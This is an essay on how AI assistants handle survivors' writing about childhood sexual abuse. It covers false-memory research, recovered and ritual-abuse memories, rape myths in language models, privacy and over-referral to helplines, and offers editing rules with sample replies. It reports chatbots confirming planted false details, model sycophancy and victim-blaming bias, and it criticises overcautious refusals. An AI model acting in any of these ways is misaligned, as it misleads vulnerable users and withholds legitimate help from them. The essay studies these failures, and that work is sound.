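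In the best-known experiment on false childhood memories, published in 1995, researchers gave 24 students a made-up story about getting lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five. Around a quarter came to accept it as a memory. A larger replication in 2023 found 35%, but that result is disputed. In a reanalysis discussed by Drouin and colleagues, Andrews and Brewin concluded that about half of the fullest "false" memories may have described real earlier events. In another study, 70% of participants seemed to remember a crime they had never committed, but the figure fell to 26–30% when other researchers separated memories from mere beliefs.

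*False memories in forensic psychology* points out that making someone misremember a detail is very different from making them believe they repeatedly lived through an entire episode. If a survivor has always remembered the abuse, an assistant is much more likely to distort a detail, such as how the kitchen looked, than to create a false memory of the abuse itself.

### Chatbots and false memories

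In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could plant false details in a witness's memory. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery and randomly divided them into four groups of 50. One group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false information. One of these mentioned where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot.

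One group answered these questions on a form, and another answered them in a chat with a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The last group talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details and usually elaborate on them. The table shows how often people accepted the five false details in the memory test.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
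|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are shares of answers, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe them as shares of users. On the first day, people in the GPT-4 group accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, compared with 0.54 in the group that saw no questions. Both chatbots asked the same questions, so GPT-4's feedback seems to have added about half a false detail per person. A week later, the GPT-4 group was still more confident in its false memories than the group that saw no questions. The difference in the number of false memories had narrowed, because the group that saw no questions now remembered less accurately.

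In one exchange, a participant wasn't sure that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match the records, and the participant later reported seeing one.

The same research group ran a second experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). In it, 180 people read an article, then some read a summary of it and others discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading chatbot produced more false recollections than a misleading summary did. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* adds that people became less confident in their correct memories, which hadn't happened in the robbery experiment. It also notes that the researchers tested memory immediately, on material with no personal importance to the participants.

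No independent team appears to have replicated either experiment. The researchers also told their chatbots to mislead people, which companies don't do with ordinary assistants, so the rates probably overstate what happens when a survivor asks for an edit. But a survivor who asks an assistant to fill a gap is herself asking for invented details, and she has no video to check them against. Personal material may also be more persuasive. Chan and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 423 people in which 30.4% formed a false memory. The rate was 46.1% when the suggestion included facts about the person and asked them to imagine the event, without showing a photograph. Asking an assistant to write a vivid scene from childhood notes creates fairly similar conditions.

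### Why a wrong detail matters

Readers of memoir generally accept that nobody remembers dialogue word for word from the age of eight, but relatives may be less forgiving. If the assistant adds a car to the scene and the survivor's brother knows that the family didn't own one until two years later, he can prove that detail wrong. He may then use the error to dismiss the abuse as well, which he can neither prove nor disprove. If the same mistake appeared in a police statement, a defence lawyer could use it to argue that the survivor's memory is unreliable in general.

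Invented details can also harm an innocent person. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Melvin Quinney, who was sentenced to 20 years in prison in 1991, largely because his ten-year-old son testified that Quinney had abused him. Family, friends and psychologists had suggested the abuse to the boy, who at first denied it. The son withdrew the claim in 2014 and got his father cleared in 2023.

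An assistant can avoid most of this danger by helping the survivor write what she remembers and refusing only to invent details. Refusing to help with the chapter at all is much less useful, because she might then turn to a cousin or a ghostwriter who is willing to guess what happened.

### Recovered memories

The hardest request comes from someone who suspects they were abused and asks the assistant to help them remember it. Psychologists have argued for more than 30 years about recovered memories, which are memories a person was unaware of until they came back.

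In the 1990s, some therapists believed that the mind could unconsciously repress a trauma and that therapy could retrieve it intact. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists* lists hypnosis, guided imagery, dream analysis and telling patients to remember among their methods. Many memory researchers thought these methods were creating false memories, and the argument reached the courts when patients accused relatives.

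Otgaar and colleagues argue that people generally remember traumatic events well and that nobody can test a theory about memories that are inaccessible by definition. They worry that belief in such memories survives among therapists and leads some to suggest abuse to patients. Their review covers 17 articles on "retractors", people who reported abuse and later decided that it hadn't happened. One of them, Lynn Price Gondolf, told a therapist that her uncle had repeatedly raped her when she was a child. The therapist thought her symptoms were too severe to be fully explained by that and kept suggesting that her parents had abused her too. She came to believe it, but took back the accusation against her parents years later.

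*Tilting at Windmills* (Brewin, 2020) replies that there is little objective evidence of the problem Otgaar describes. Brewin points to a long-standing consensus that recovered memories can be genuine, false or a mixture of the two, and notes that recovered memories also occur in therapies that don't use suggestion. A rejoinder, *Belief in Unconscious Repressed Memory Persists*, calls the evidence for unconscious repression weak or non-existent, and welcomes that Brewin seems sceptical of it too.

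Otgaar and colleagues also accept that a recovered memory can be true, so the two sides are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. A person may have talked about the abuse years ago and forgotten the conversation. Or they may have always remembered what happened but only later understood that it was abuse, as did about a third of the people with recovered memories in a French survey. *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* likewise argues that ordinary memory processes can explain at least some cases. A retraction doesn't prove that a memory was false, since a person can withdraw a true account. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how often therapists create false memories.

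An assistant can't tell a true recovered memory from a false one. If it responds to "help me remember" by making up a scene, or asks the user to picture the room and describe who comes in, it is using much the same techniques that got therapists into trouble. If it tells the user the memory is probably false, it may be dismissing a real crime.

Refusing would stop the assistant from making suggestions, but survivors could still encounter them elsewhere. In the same French survey, 90% of the memories people had previously been unaware of were recovered outside therapy, through conversations with peers or media coverage of abuse. A survivor refused by a chatbot could easily turn to a forum where strangers are eager to interpret their symptoms.

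### Organised and ritual abuse

British police chiefs use the term "organised ritual abuse" for abuse by groups that target children, and often adults, and use rituals to control, silence and terrorise them. According to eWEEK, NAPAC, the charity whose callers mentioned ChatGPT, has seen a sustained rise in reports of this abuse over 18 months, whereas earlier increases were short and clustered around certain religious or supernatural dates.

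NAPAC's figures don't clearly show that chatbots caused the rise. The charity says about 3.5% of callers disclosed ritual or organised abuse between October 2019 and May 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Over the nine years to early 2026, the proportion of calls was almost the same, at 3.6%. A nine-year average could hide a recent increase, but NAPAC would have to publish yearly figures to show one.

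People who find the calls encouraging point out that such abuse has happened. Hanson and Brown (2026), in *Shining a light on Organised Ritual Abuse*, count at least 14 British cases with convictions for child sexual abuse in which courts widely acknowledged ritual elements. In one, in Nottinghamshire, ten adults were convicted of abuse relating to 12 children, but the case was later wrongly remembered as a false scare. Hanson and Brown argue that survivors leave out the ritual elements because they expect disbelief. For these survivors, a chatbot's response may be the first that doesn't express disbelief.

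Others think assistants are too quick to believe users. *AI Therapy, the Return of Ritual Abuse Narratives*, an article on the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, recalls the "satanic panic" of the 1980s and 1990s, when accusations of satanism and witchcraft led to discrimination against people with no connection to abuse. Therapists worry that chatbots tend to affirm what users tell them, and so could turn a vague fear into a firm belief about a cult. The article adds that no evidence of a similar rise in other countries has emerged.

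Fourteen cases over four decades prove that the crime exists, but they can't show whether a particular caller's memory is accurate. And no published chat shows ChatGPT suggesting ritual abuse to someone who hadn't mentioned it. The transcripts could settle much of this by showing who raised the subject first. Both camps could probably accept the position in NAPAC's *New Report and Guidance on Organised Ritual Abuse*, which calls for professionals to take testimony seriously and investigate it properly. The report also rejects "sensationalised conspiracy fictions", which NAPAC thinks have helped to keep the real crimes hidden.

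Flatly refusing to discuss ritual abuse would avoid reinforcing a false belief, but it could seriously harm someone whose account is true. Hanson and Brown quote a survivor whose psychiatrist diagnosed "false memory syndrome" within 15 minutes, and who left feeling more suicidal than they had in years.

### Blame and agreement

An assistant can stick to the facts and still give a harmful reply. Rape myths are false beliefs that blame victims or excuse abusers. Loughborough University's *Study finds myths about male rape can influence how jurors judge cases* lists several, including that men cannot really be raped, that a real victim would physically resist, and that physical arousal means consent. Survivors sometimes apply such myths to themselves. *Understanding Discussions of Sexual Assault in Young Women*, which analysed posts on a peer-support app, had a category for people who wrote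 that the assault was their own fault because they hadn't said no.

In *Reproduced by the Machine* (2026), Peleg-Koriat and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet for these myths. They used ten scenarios in which someone shared another person's intimate images without consent, and looked at how long the relationship had lasted, what part the victim had played and how much the images showed. According to a summary by Omnicuris, an education site for doctors, every model held the perpetrator primarily responsible, but several replies contained subtler bias. Grok 3 came closest to the myths, especially in more complex scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least inclined to blame victims. Claude 4 Sonnet often declined to answer when the images were more revealing.

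The ranking is of little use to someone choosing an assistant now, because the summary gives no rates, there were only ten scenarios, and newer models have since replaced all four. A child can't consent, which should make some of the myths easier for a model to reject when the abuse happened in childhood. Other myths carry over easily to childhood abuse, such as the idea that a real victim would have fought back or told someone.

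Male survivors may have particular reason for concern. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues took 475 Reddit posts about relationships, swapped the genders of the victim and the perpetrator, and asked four models to assess each version for abuse. They report that the results varied substantially. The posts were about partners, but a model that judges the same act differently when a woman commits it might also play down an aunt's abuse of her nephew.

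Models also tend to agree too readily with users, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had become too flattering and agreeable. In the robbery experiment, confirmation from GPT-4 led people to accept more false details than the same questions did alone. Dohnány and colleagues propose that over long conversations, the user's beliefs shape the model's replies and the replies strengthen those beliefs. Their framework is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens to survivors.

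An assistant's tendency to agree is a particular problem when survivors blame themselves. A memoirist might write "I let him do it" because she believed it at nine. An editor should leave the sentence alone, since it records what the child believed and the adult narrator can answer it later. But if she then asks whether it really was her fault, an assistant that agrees has endorsed the myth that children are to blame for their abuse. Sycophancy can also make a survivor more certain of a suspicion about someone else. She may start by guessing "My mother must have known" and, after an hour of sympathetic replies, state it as fact in the chapter.

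Claude 4 Sonnet gave no answer on some scenarios, which avoided blaming anyone, but a survivor who then asks people instead may hear the same myths from them. *Rape myths and juror decision-making in sexual assault cases* combined 20 studies with 7,682 mock jurors and found a fairly strong correlation (0.52) between accepting such myths and blaming the victim. The correlation between accepting them and judging the defendant less guilty was much weaker (0.16).

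### Who else can read the conversation

Chat services normally store conversations so users can return to them, and some also carry personal details from one chat into the next. A memoir draft about abuse therefore sits on a company's servers, along with the names of the abuser, siblings and anyone else in the story, none of whom agreed to it. If the survivor uses an app that runs on another company's model, both companies may hold a copy.

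OpenAI staff review flagged text, so a mistaken flag can lead a stranger to read an account that the survivor has shown nobody else. Their review may also be the quickest way to correct the mistake.

Deleting a chat doesn't guarantee that it is gone, because a court can order the company to keep it. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output from chats that users had deleted. The obligation to keep saving new chats ended that September.

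In a survivor's own court case, the other side could ask the survivor for relevant drafts or try to get them from the company that runs the assistant. Rules on this differ between countries, but conversations with a chatbot generally lack the legal protection that conversations with a lawyer or therapist often have. The drafts could be awkward in court because memoirists change details, for example by trying two versions of the same evening or moving an event from spring to autumn because the chapter reads better. A log showing that the assistant suggested a detail the survivor later swore to would be especially damaging.

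The same log can also protect a survivor. If it shows that she typed a detail before the assistant mentioned it, the other side will find it much harder to argue that the chatbot suggested it to her. A survivor who expects a case should therefore get legal advice before deleting anything, also because deleting evidence at that stage may be unlawful.

Refusing does almost nothing to protect a survivor's privacy, because they have already sent the text. If they then paste the chapter into another company's assistant, two companies have it. Referring them to a helpline may create another record. Australian Greens' *1800 RESPECT women's privacy* (2026) relays a news report that perpetrators were obtaining victims' records every week from 1800RESPECT, Australia's national sexual and family violence helpline. The Greens were using the report to attack the government, so it needs independent confirmation,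 but a confidential service can also face demands for its records.

### Relying on the assistant

A survivor whose friends have reacted badly may find an assistant so much easier to talk to that they stop trying to talk to people.

The evidence so far consists mostly of individual cases. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users to withdraw from real relationships and, in some cases, supported suicidal plans. For *Mirror Mirror*, Futurism interviewed Chad Nicholls, a machine-learning researcher who grew up in an abusive religious community and told ChatGPT about it. He says that during an obsession lasting about six months, the chatbot took on a religious tone, although he is no longer religious. He felt manipulated, and the only explanation he could find was the long-term memory feature, which let details of his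 past carry over into later chats.

Frequent use of an assistant doesn't show dependence. A survivor might paste in a chapter every Sunday just to fix the punctuation, and some people use an assistant to help them talk to other people, such as the patients who bring chat transcripts to their therapists. It would be more worrying if a survivor cancelled therapy because the chatbot was easier to talk to, or stopped showing drafts to a trusted friend. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens, and Our Wave's *Are AI tools safe for survivors* points out that there is no validated benchmark for the safety of AI tools for survivors of sexual violence.

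Refusing would reduce the time a survivor spends with an assistant, but it wouldn't give them a person to talk to instead. The Department of Social Services' *1800RESPECT independent evaluation final report* (2026) found that the Australian helpline met immediate needs for emotional support and information but was less effective for people with complex problems. The helpline's counselling is also short-term by design. A survivor who spends two years writing a book can't get feedback on the chapters from a helpline.

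### Users who are still in danger

Everything above assumes that the writer is an adult and that the abuse is over, but an assistant can't be sure of either. A 14-year-old may present last week's abuse as a short story for school, or write in the past tense because most stories are written that way. An adult may still live with the abuser, and some organised groups continue to abuse people after they grow up.

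Children use chatbots, including some that companies didn't design for them. In Australia, 5% of those aged 10 to 17 had used the companion service Character.AI, according to eSafety. Staff at a children's helpline can act on what they hear. Counsellors at Australia's Kids Helpline contacted police or child protection authorities 5,190 times in 2025, according to The Daily Aus' *Kids Helpline contacts authorities 5,190 times in 2025* (2026). If an assistant does what the 14-year-old asked by correcting the tenses in her story, then just wishes her luck with the assignment, it may have missed her attempt to tell someone.

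An assistant that refused would miss it too, and might do more harm. Kids Helpline warned that many young people already put off seeking help because they fear judgement, and a notice about prohibited content could confirm that fear. A child who gets such a notice may decide that an adult would respond the same way. Whether the assistant helped or refused, the conversation can also put her at risk if the abuser checks her phone.

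Treating every account as an emergency is also a mistake. A woman of 50 who writes about a stepfather who died in 1998 doesn't need advice to contact child protection, and if she gets it every time she works on the chapter, she will learn to ignore it. The assistant has to look for signs of current danger, such as a visit planned for Friday or a younger sister still in the house. When the signs are unclear, it can ask in one sentence whether the writer is safe now and still provide the edit.

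## What would truthful, non-graphic help look like?

Writers have long looked for ways to make readers understand that an adult sexually abused a child without having them look at the child as the abuser did. This is also the main problem for an assistant helping a survivor write. Most of the writers' solutions are techniques, such as choosing where a scene stops or who passes judgment on it, and an assistant can help a survivor with nearly all of them.

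### How published writers do it

The simplest technique is to name the abuse early. Neige Sinno's memoir *Sad Tiger* is about the stepfather who raped her from around the age of seven, and its first subheading is "Portrait of my rapist". The reader knows at once what he did, so Sinno can write about something else. According to Kearney's *Tangled Reality*, she tries three times to describe him and reports that he loved butter and burned easily in the sun. These details don't explain the rapes, and Sinno admits that the portrait has failed. She identifies him by what he did and who he was to her. Publishers Weekly's review of *Sad Tiger* notes that she never gives his name.

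A child often can't judge what is happening, so in many memoirs the adult narrator judges it instead. In *Consent*, Vanessa Springora describes how a celebrated French writer of about 50, whom she calls G., abused her from the age of 14. The Spectator describes her contempt for him as "cool and sardonic". She observes that this supposedly wild artist published one book a year, like a metronome, because he needed the money. The joke isn't sexual, but it makes her opinion of him clear. Sinno is more direct. In a 2025 interview with Biles, *Neige Sinno*, she said that her stepfather abused her because he could, and that he chose to.

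In *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings* (1969), Maya Angelou recounts how her mother's boyfriend raped her when she was eight. Before that, she was lonely and mistook his attention for a father's affection. Angelou records the mistake as she made it then, and an adult reader sees the danger that the child can't. An editor who corrected the misunderstanding would remove the best evidence of how the man got close to her.

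Angelou also gives far more space to the aftermath than to the rape. A court convicted the man, but he was soon free, and then someone killed him. The child believed her testimony had caused his death, and for years she hardly spoke to anyone except her brother. Readers will probably remember her silence more than anything else in the chapter.

A metaphor can express what the abuse felt like without describing it. In a passage Healey quotes in *The Power and Perils of Storytelling*, Springora writes that her body was made of paper and that ink ran in her veins. The metaphor is exact because G., her abuser, was a novelist who turned her into material. Carlini Versini, a literary scholar, argues that writing was itself part of the predation.

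Writers can also stop a scene before the abuse. A chapter might follow a boy upstairs, break off as his uncle reaches for the light switch, and resume at breakfast. Most readers will understand, but some won't, and a relative who wants to deny the abuse can claim the scene is about something else. This approach works best if the narrator names the abuse elsewhere in the book, even in half a sentence.

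Survivors sometimes hear that writing about their abuse is too self-indulgent to be worth the effort. In *Body Work* (2022), a book about writing memoir, the essayist Melissa Febos rejects the idea that writing about trauma is navel-gazing and argues that a book can be both healing and serious art. Sinno disagrees about the healing, at least in her own case, and told Biles that she was just trying to make the best work of art she could. An assistant doesn't have to take sides, and when a survivor asks about the rhythm of a sentence, it can help by answering that question.

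### The case against restraint

Leaving things out can also falsify a story. A family that has called the abuse "that business with Grandad" for thirty years may be comfortable with a tasteful memoir. Sinno told Outlook India's *Books Give Voice To What Is Unsaid, Unthought And Forbidden* that the problem is less that victims don't talk than that nobody can hear them. People would rather say it's awful and think about something else. A book that always cuts away from the abuse makes this easy, and may leave readers believing the abuse was milder than it was.

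Some of the best writers on the subject have therefore chosen to be explicit. Kearney finds parts of *Sad Tiger* shockingly detailed. Dorothy Allison's largely autobiographical novel *Bastard Out of Carolina* is also explicit about the stepfather's violence. Yet Allison dislikes most writing about abuse because it tends to eroticise the abuse, according to Fresh Air's *Dorothy Allison*. She evidently thinks a writer can show a great deal without presenting the child as the abuser saw her.

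Other people haven't always accepted that distinction. When Allison spoke at a conference in 1982, some protesters accused her of supporting the sexual abuse of children because her writing was graphic, according to CHISE's *Dorothy Allison*. People can make the same mistake as a classifier, even when they have much more context.

Sinno seems torn. In a passage quoted in The Metropolitan Review's *There Is No Real Lolita*, she wants to know exactly what the abuser did and how many times, but she loathes the thought of a reader searching her book for that and learning nothing else from it. She also suggests telling such stories indirectly, through people affected by the abuse who weren't its main victims.

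The case against restraint is convincing as an argument about literature. An assistant's limits are no guide to what makes a memoir good, so it shouldn't tell a survivor that the restrained version is better. But the argument doesn't show that assistants should work on graphic passages, because the reasons against doing so concern what anyone, survivor or not, could get by asking.

Plain wording can also disturb the reader. Allison said in Literary Hub's *Dorothy Allison on the Necessity of Making Readers Uncomfortable* that in the writing she loves, the language is comforting "while the content is profoundly disturbing". The sentence "My grandfather raped me on Sundays, after church" doesn't describe the act, but most families would still find it distasteful.

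### A standard for help

These examples suggest five rules for an assistant. The table applies them to one invented sentence: "When I was eight my uncle sexually abused me, and I told my aunt I had a stomach ache."

| Rule | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Name the abuse and who did it | "When I was eight something happened to me" |
| Add no sexual detail | Any new description of the abuse |
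| Invent no facts | "and that night I told my aunt" |
| Keep the writer's words and meaning | "I reported physical symptoms to a relative" |
| Do not soften or excuse | "my uncle, who was lonely, crossed a line" |

The first rule needs some care, because a narrator may be unable to name what happened. Salon's *"My Dark Vanessa" author* (2020) explains that the narrator of Kate Elizabeth Russell's novel *My Dark Vanessa*, a woman in her thirties who still takes her former English teacher's calls, can't call what he did to her abuse. If an assistant wrote "abuse" into her narration, it would ruin the book. The rule should therefore apply to what the assistant writes in its own voice, such as a summary or a comment. In the survivor's text, the assistant can only ask whether the reader will understand.

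Even in a comment, the assistant should use the survivor's own word if they have chosen one. Sinno prefers "victim" to "survivor" because, as Kearney reports, she thinks rape is by definition something done to a person against her will. The Spectator suggests that "rape" is too simple a word for what G. did to Springora. If the survivor hasn't found a word yet, the assistant can write "what he did to you" until they do. But if they have described an adult's sexual acts against a child and ask whether it was abuse, the assistant should say yes.

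An assistant can invent a fact just by choosing an age. Sinno doesn't know whether she was "seven, eight or nine" when the abuse began, partly because her mother remembers it differently. If an assistant settled on eight, the sentence would be tidier but false. Sinno keeps the uncertainty in the book, although she knows that readers who doubt one detail may end up doubting everything.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already contains a similar rule for sensitive material such as gore. When editing or translating such material, the assistant should use only what the user supplied and not infer the missing parts. OpenAI could easily apply the same rule to non-graphic testimony, where an invented detail does at least as much damage.

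Keeping the writer's own words matters more here than in most editing. The Spectator mentions that G. insisted on doing Springora's literature homework for her. An assistant doesn't share his motives, but a survivor whose abuser controlled what she said may care a great deal whether the finished sentences are hers.

Borrowed vocabulary causes a similar problem. Allison told Olander (2002), in *A Conversation with Dorothy Allison*, that she once wrote for other lesbian feminists in a shared political language. When she joined a more varied workshop, a preacher in the group had no idea what she meant by "patriarchy", and some of her material suddenly seemed false to her. An assistant can easily slip into the shared language of therapy. "I began to process my trauma" may be accurate, but it's a poor replacement for "I stopped sleeping with the light on."

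The rules can conflict. A survivor may write that her uncle was lonely, which sounds like an excuse. The assistant should still leave the sentence alone, because the last rule covers only what the assistant adds. If she asks for feedback, it can point out that a reader might take the line as an excuse and let her decide whether she wants that.

### Four requests

The people, texts and replies in these examples are invented.

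**A journal entry.** A man of 50 writes that his uncle sexually abused him as a boy. He still misses going fishing with his uncle, and he is ashamed that he has kept the rod. He asks what is wrong with him. A good reply could be:

> I don't think missing him means something is wrong with you. You were a child, and your uncle chose to abuse you. He also took you fishing, and you can miss that without excusing him. Many people have loved someone who hurt them. If you want to write more, you could start with where you keep the rod and what you think when you see it. It's also fine to stop here for today.

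In the reply, the assistant answers his question before offering anything else. It says who was responsible and doesn't tell him whether he loved or hated his uncle. It doesn't ask what his uncle did, because it doesn't need to know.

Memoirists have trouble with mixed feelings too. Jeannie Vanasco wrote a book about a friend who had raped her, though not in childhood. In So to Speak's *On “Things We Didn’t Talk About When I Was a Girl”*, she explains that she first grouped her good memories of him at the beginning, which unbalanced the book. She moved some of them to later chapters to remind readers why she found it hard to hate him. The man with the fishing rod doesn't need that balance in his journal, because he has no reader to persuade.

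A hopeful ending can lead a model to overestimate how far a survivor has recovered. Holden reports that Sachiko Kita, who directs a trauma institute in Japan, built an AI tool to classify survivors' recovery and ran it on interviews with 17 of them. Its ratings agreed very poorly with those of trained interviewers. If someone described overwhelming distress but ended with one hopeful remark, the tool tended to rate them as more recovered. This is limited evidence, but a model could make the same mistake with a journal entry. If the man had ended his with "Anyway, I'm fine", a reply congratulating him on his progress would ignore everything before it.

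A woman submits a 14-paragraph chapter of her memoir and asks for a line edit. Paragraph nine describes her childhood abuse in sexual detail, so the assistant can't return that paragraph in any form.

> I've edited every paragraph except the ninth. I can't rewrite or repeat that one, because it describes the sexual abuse of a child in detail, and I don't produce text like that for anyone, even when it's true. Writing about what someone did to you is not wrong. The other 13 paragraphs are below, with my changes marked. Paragraph ten now begins with "he", since readers will know from the ninth who you mean. If it would help, I can suggest one sentence that says what he did without describing it. You could also ask a human editor you trust to work on the ninth paragraph.

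In a comparable example from OpenAI's document, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The approved reply declines and offers several ways to deal with the delay, while a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" counts as a violation. OpenAI also requires an assistant that leaves something out because of local law to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. If an assistant did the same when it softened a survivor's writing, the change would not go unnoticed.

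When an assistant won't edit a passage, it can take responsibility without blaming the survivor by calling this a limit on what it produces. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues preferred the chatbot Replika's apology that it was still learning to talk about a topic, because this didn't blame her. The aim is good, but the same apology would be untrue here. The assistant isn't learning to edit the passage, and the survivor might come back every month to check whether it can yet.

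The sentence "Writing about what someone did to you is not wrong" is also deliberately worded. It reassures a survivor without approving of anything an impostor might have typed. The reply also contains no promises about filters or the law.

However it is worded, a refusal will hurt, because the one paragraph the assistant won't edit may be the one that took a survivor ten years to write. She would be better off knowing about this limit before she pastes the paragraph in. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues wanted assistants to explain their limits at the start, and one called such information "another word for care". A writing app could state on its first screen that it edits accounts of abuse but not sexual descriptions of it. She could then leave the passage in her own file and send the rest.

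A single explanation may not be enough, however. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may drop parts of a conversation when it gets too long, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. By her eighth chapter, a survivor could be talking to an assistant that no longer has her explanation of the project. If a new passage seems ambiguous, the assistant should ask about it before assuming the worst. One of the users suggested that the assistant say what the message seems to mean and ask, "Am I right?"

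**A poem.** The poet sends three lines and asks whether to end there:

> He said it was our secret.
> I was seven and I kept it
> the way I kept my teeth.

A useful reply is short, because the question was:

> Yes, I'd end on "teeth". It's the first thing in the poem that belongs to the child and not to him. I'd keep "secret", since it's his word and the child doesn't have another one yet. A reader may not be sure what the secret was. If you want them to know, you could say it in the title and leave the poem as it is.

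In the reply, the assistant gives an opinion of the poem rather than just praising the poet's courage, and it doesn't ask whether the abuse happened. It asks once whether the poem should name the abuse and leaves the decision to the poet, who may want the reader to be unsure.

A request for new lines would be harder to handle, because the companies' rules don't clearly cover writing in an abused child's voice. The assistant could still offer lines about the house, the school or the tin where the teeth were, and leave anything about the abuse to the poet. Some poets will find that too limited to be useful.

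A novelist wants a first draft of a scene from an autobiographical novel and supplies notes. In the notes, a girl called Ruth has a violin lesson, and her teacher, Mr Hale, sexually abuses her. Afterwards she sits on a wall outside and then tells her mother that the bus didn't come.

> "Ruth was still on the wall at seven o'clock, with the violin case across her knees. She told her mother that the bus hadn't come. She was thirty-one before she told anyone that Mr Hale had sexually abused her, and even then she began with the bus." I started after the lesson and didn't describe the abuse. I invented the violin case on her knees, the time and her age when she told someone, so you can change anything that doesn't belong in your book.

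This draft cuts away from the abuse and shows the aftermath, but it still names the abuse and the abuser. Invention is normal in a novel, so the rule against it changes here to let the assistant add ordinary details. The assistant should list these additions, because a novelist who draws on her own life may later need to know which details she remembered and which the assistant added.

The assistant also doesn't ask whether Ruth is the author. According to MEL Magazine, Russell had worked on *My Dark Vanessa* for nearly 20 years when, two months before publication, another writer all but accused her of plagiarising a memoir. Russell then told her readers that her own experiences as a teenager had inspired the novel. Allison told Olander that fiction is the only place where she has privacy, and she recommends it to young writers because it's safer to write and to live with afterwards. An assistant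 that required novelists to disclose their own experiences before it helped them would take that safety away.

### When to mention support services

None of these replies includes a helpline. Nobody in the examples mentioned danger or asked for support, and three of the four had an editorial question. A helpline number would have made the replies longer and probably more irritating.

A referral is the right response if the writer says they are thinking about suicide, are in danger now, or know that the abuser has access to a child. It also makes sense if they ask where to get help. A first disclosure is less clear. If someone writes "I've never told anyone this" above a page of notes, the assistant can do what they asked and then mention, once, that some organisations support adults who were abused as children.

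OpenAI's guidance on a different kind of danger gets the timing of warnings right. If a user on a video call leaves food on the stove, the assistant should say nothing until it sees black smoke, and an earlier warning counts as a mistake. An account of abuse that ended decades ago is upsetting to read, but unlike the smoke, it isn't a sign of present danger.

Tense often matters too. "I wanted to die when I was fifteen" in a memoir usually describes the past, whereas "I want to die" in a message about the memoir needs an immediate response. Companies may have legal reasons to respond to both. Tang and colleagues note that California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to report on how they do so. They worry that such laws encourage standard messages.

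One of the mental health professionals suggested referring the person to two services and asking which they would be more likely to use, because choosing reminds them that they have some control. One user liked the idea that an AI system could find every service in her city, but she also distrusted 988 for checking her location. The assistant can avoid that conflict by asking which country or region she is in and letting her decline to answer.

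Referrals become deflection when the assistant offers them instead of the edit, or repeats them after the survivor has said they have a therapist. General wellness advice can be worse. The woman who distrusted 988 has a disability, and she found suggestions such as taking a walk outside useless and distressing.

### What companies would have to change

An assistant can give these replies reliably only if the company's rules permit them and its filters don't block them. The easiest change would be an explicit rule that the assistant may edit, summarise or translate a non-graphic account of child sexual abuse in any literary form, whoever submits it. The rule should come with a worked example that shows a restrained memoir chapter, a good edit of it, and a refusal marked as a violation.

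OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need a clear public framework for how AI systems behave. A memoirist who has to guess whether her book counts as an "anecdote" doesn't have one. OpenAI revises the Model Spec often, most recently on 29 October 2026 according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, so adding a clarifying sentence would be routine.

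Training and testing a model on the new rule would take more work than writing it, but part of the testing process already exists. In 2025 OpenAI began collecting difficult prompts, reviewed by experts, to test how well its models follow each principle. It could add testimony to that set.

The strongest objection is that people with bad intentions can learn from a published permission how to present their requests. They would gain little from restrained text, but they will test where "non-graphic" ends. The company will have to refuse some drafts close to that line, including some survivors' true accounts.

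Human review before a ban matters more to the survivors it affects, because a wrongful ban can take away the manuscript. But it is a lot of work. In the earlier invented example, the lower threshold flagged 59,000 conversations. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person about 123 working weeks, and much of the material would be distressing and private.

A more serious objection is that someone who really is looking for abuse material can keep trying while their flagged account waits for a reviewer. A company can reduce that risk by freezing the flagged conversation at once and delaying only the decision on the account. It should still suspend people immediately for uploading known abuse images, because that evidence is much less ambiguous. For text alone, a day's delay seems justified to avoid treating a victim as an offender.

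Along with a link to appeal, a survivor should get a different reviewer from the first one, a deadline, and a statement of whether a person read the text. They should also be able to write "this is about my own childhood" without having to prove it. If the appeal succeeds, the company should restore the drafts as well as the account, and correct any report it made to an outside body.

This takes staff time, and most appeals may come from people whom the company banned correctly. Those people could also learn from detailed explanations what the filter detects. The company can withhold the score and the exact trigger but still say which rule it applied and which conversation it read. This explanation is incomplete, but it gives the survivor enough information to contest the ban.

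Advance notice of model changes would have helped Darcy, whose app for survivors failed when Google replaced the model it used. Some customers already get something similar. According to Releasebot's log, an OpenAI model for life sciences research starts in business workspaces with a two-week preview for administrators and is off by default. People who run tools for survivors could use two weeks to test whether their usual requests still work.

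Ordinary users are unlikely to read release notes, which may not contain much detail anyway. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 rule update, for example, ended with "a few other small changes and copy edits". A notice in the chat that the model has changed since the last session would reach far more people. It would also let a survivor who is suddenly refused know that the cause might be the new model rather than something they wrote.

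Keeping an old model running alongside the new one is expensive. It can also be dangerous, because a company that finds a way to get abuse material out of a model can't leave that gap open for two weeks while developers run tests. Urgent safety fixes should therefore be exempt, with same-day notice. Companies will be tempted to call every change urgent, so they should publish how often they use the exemption.

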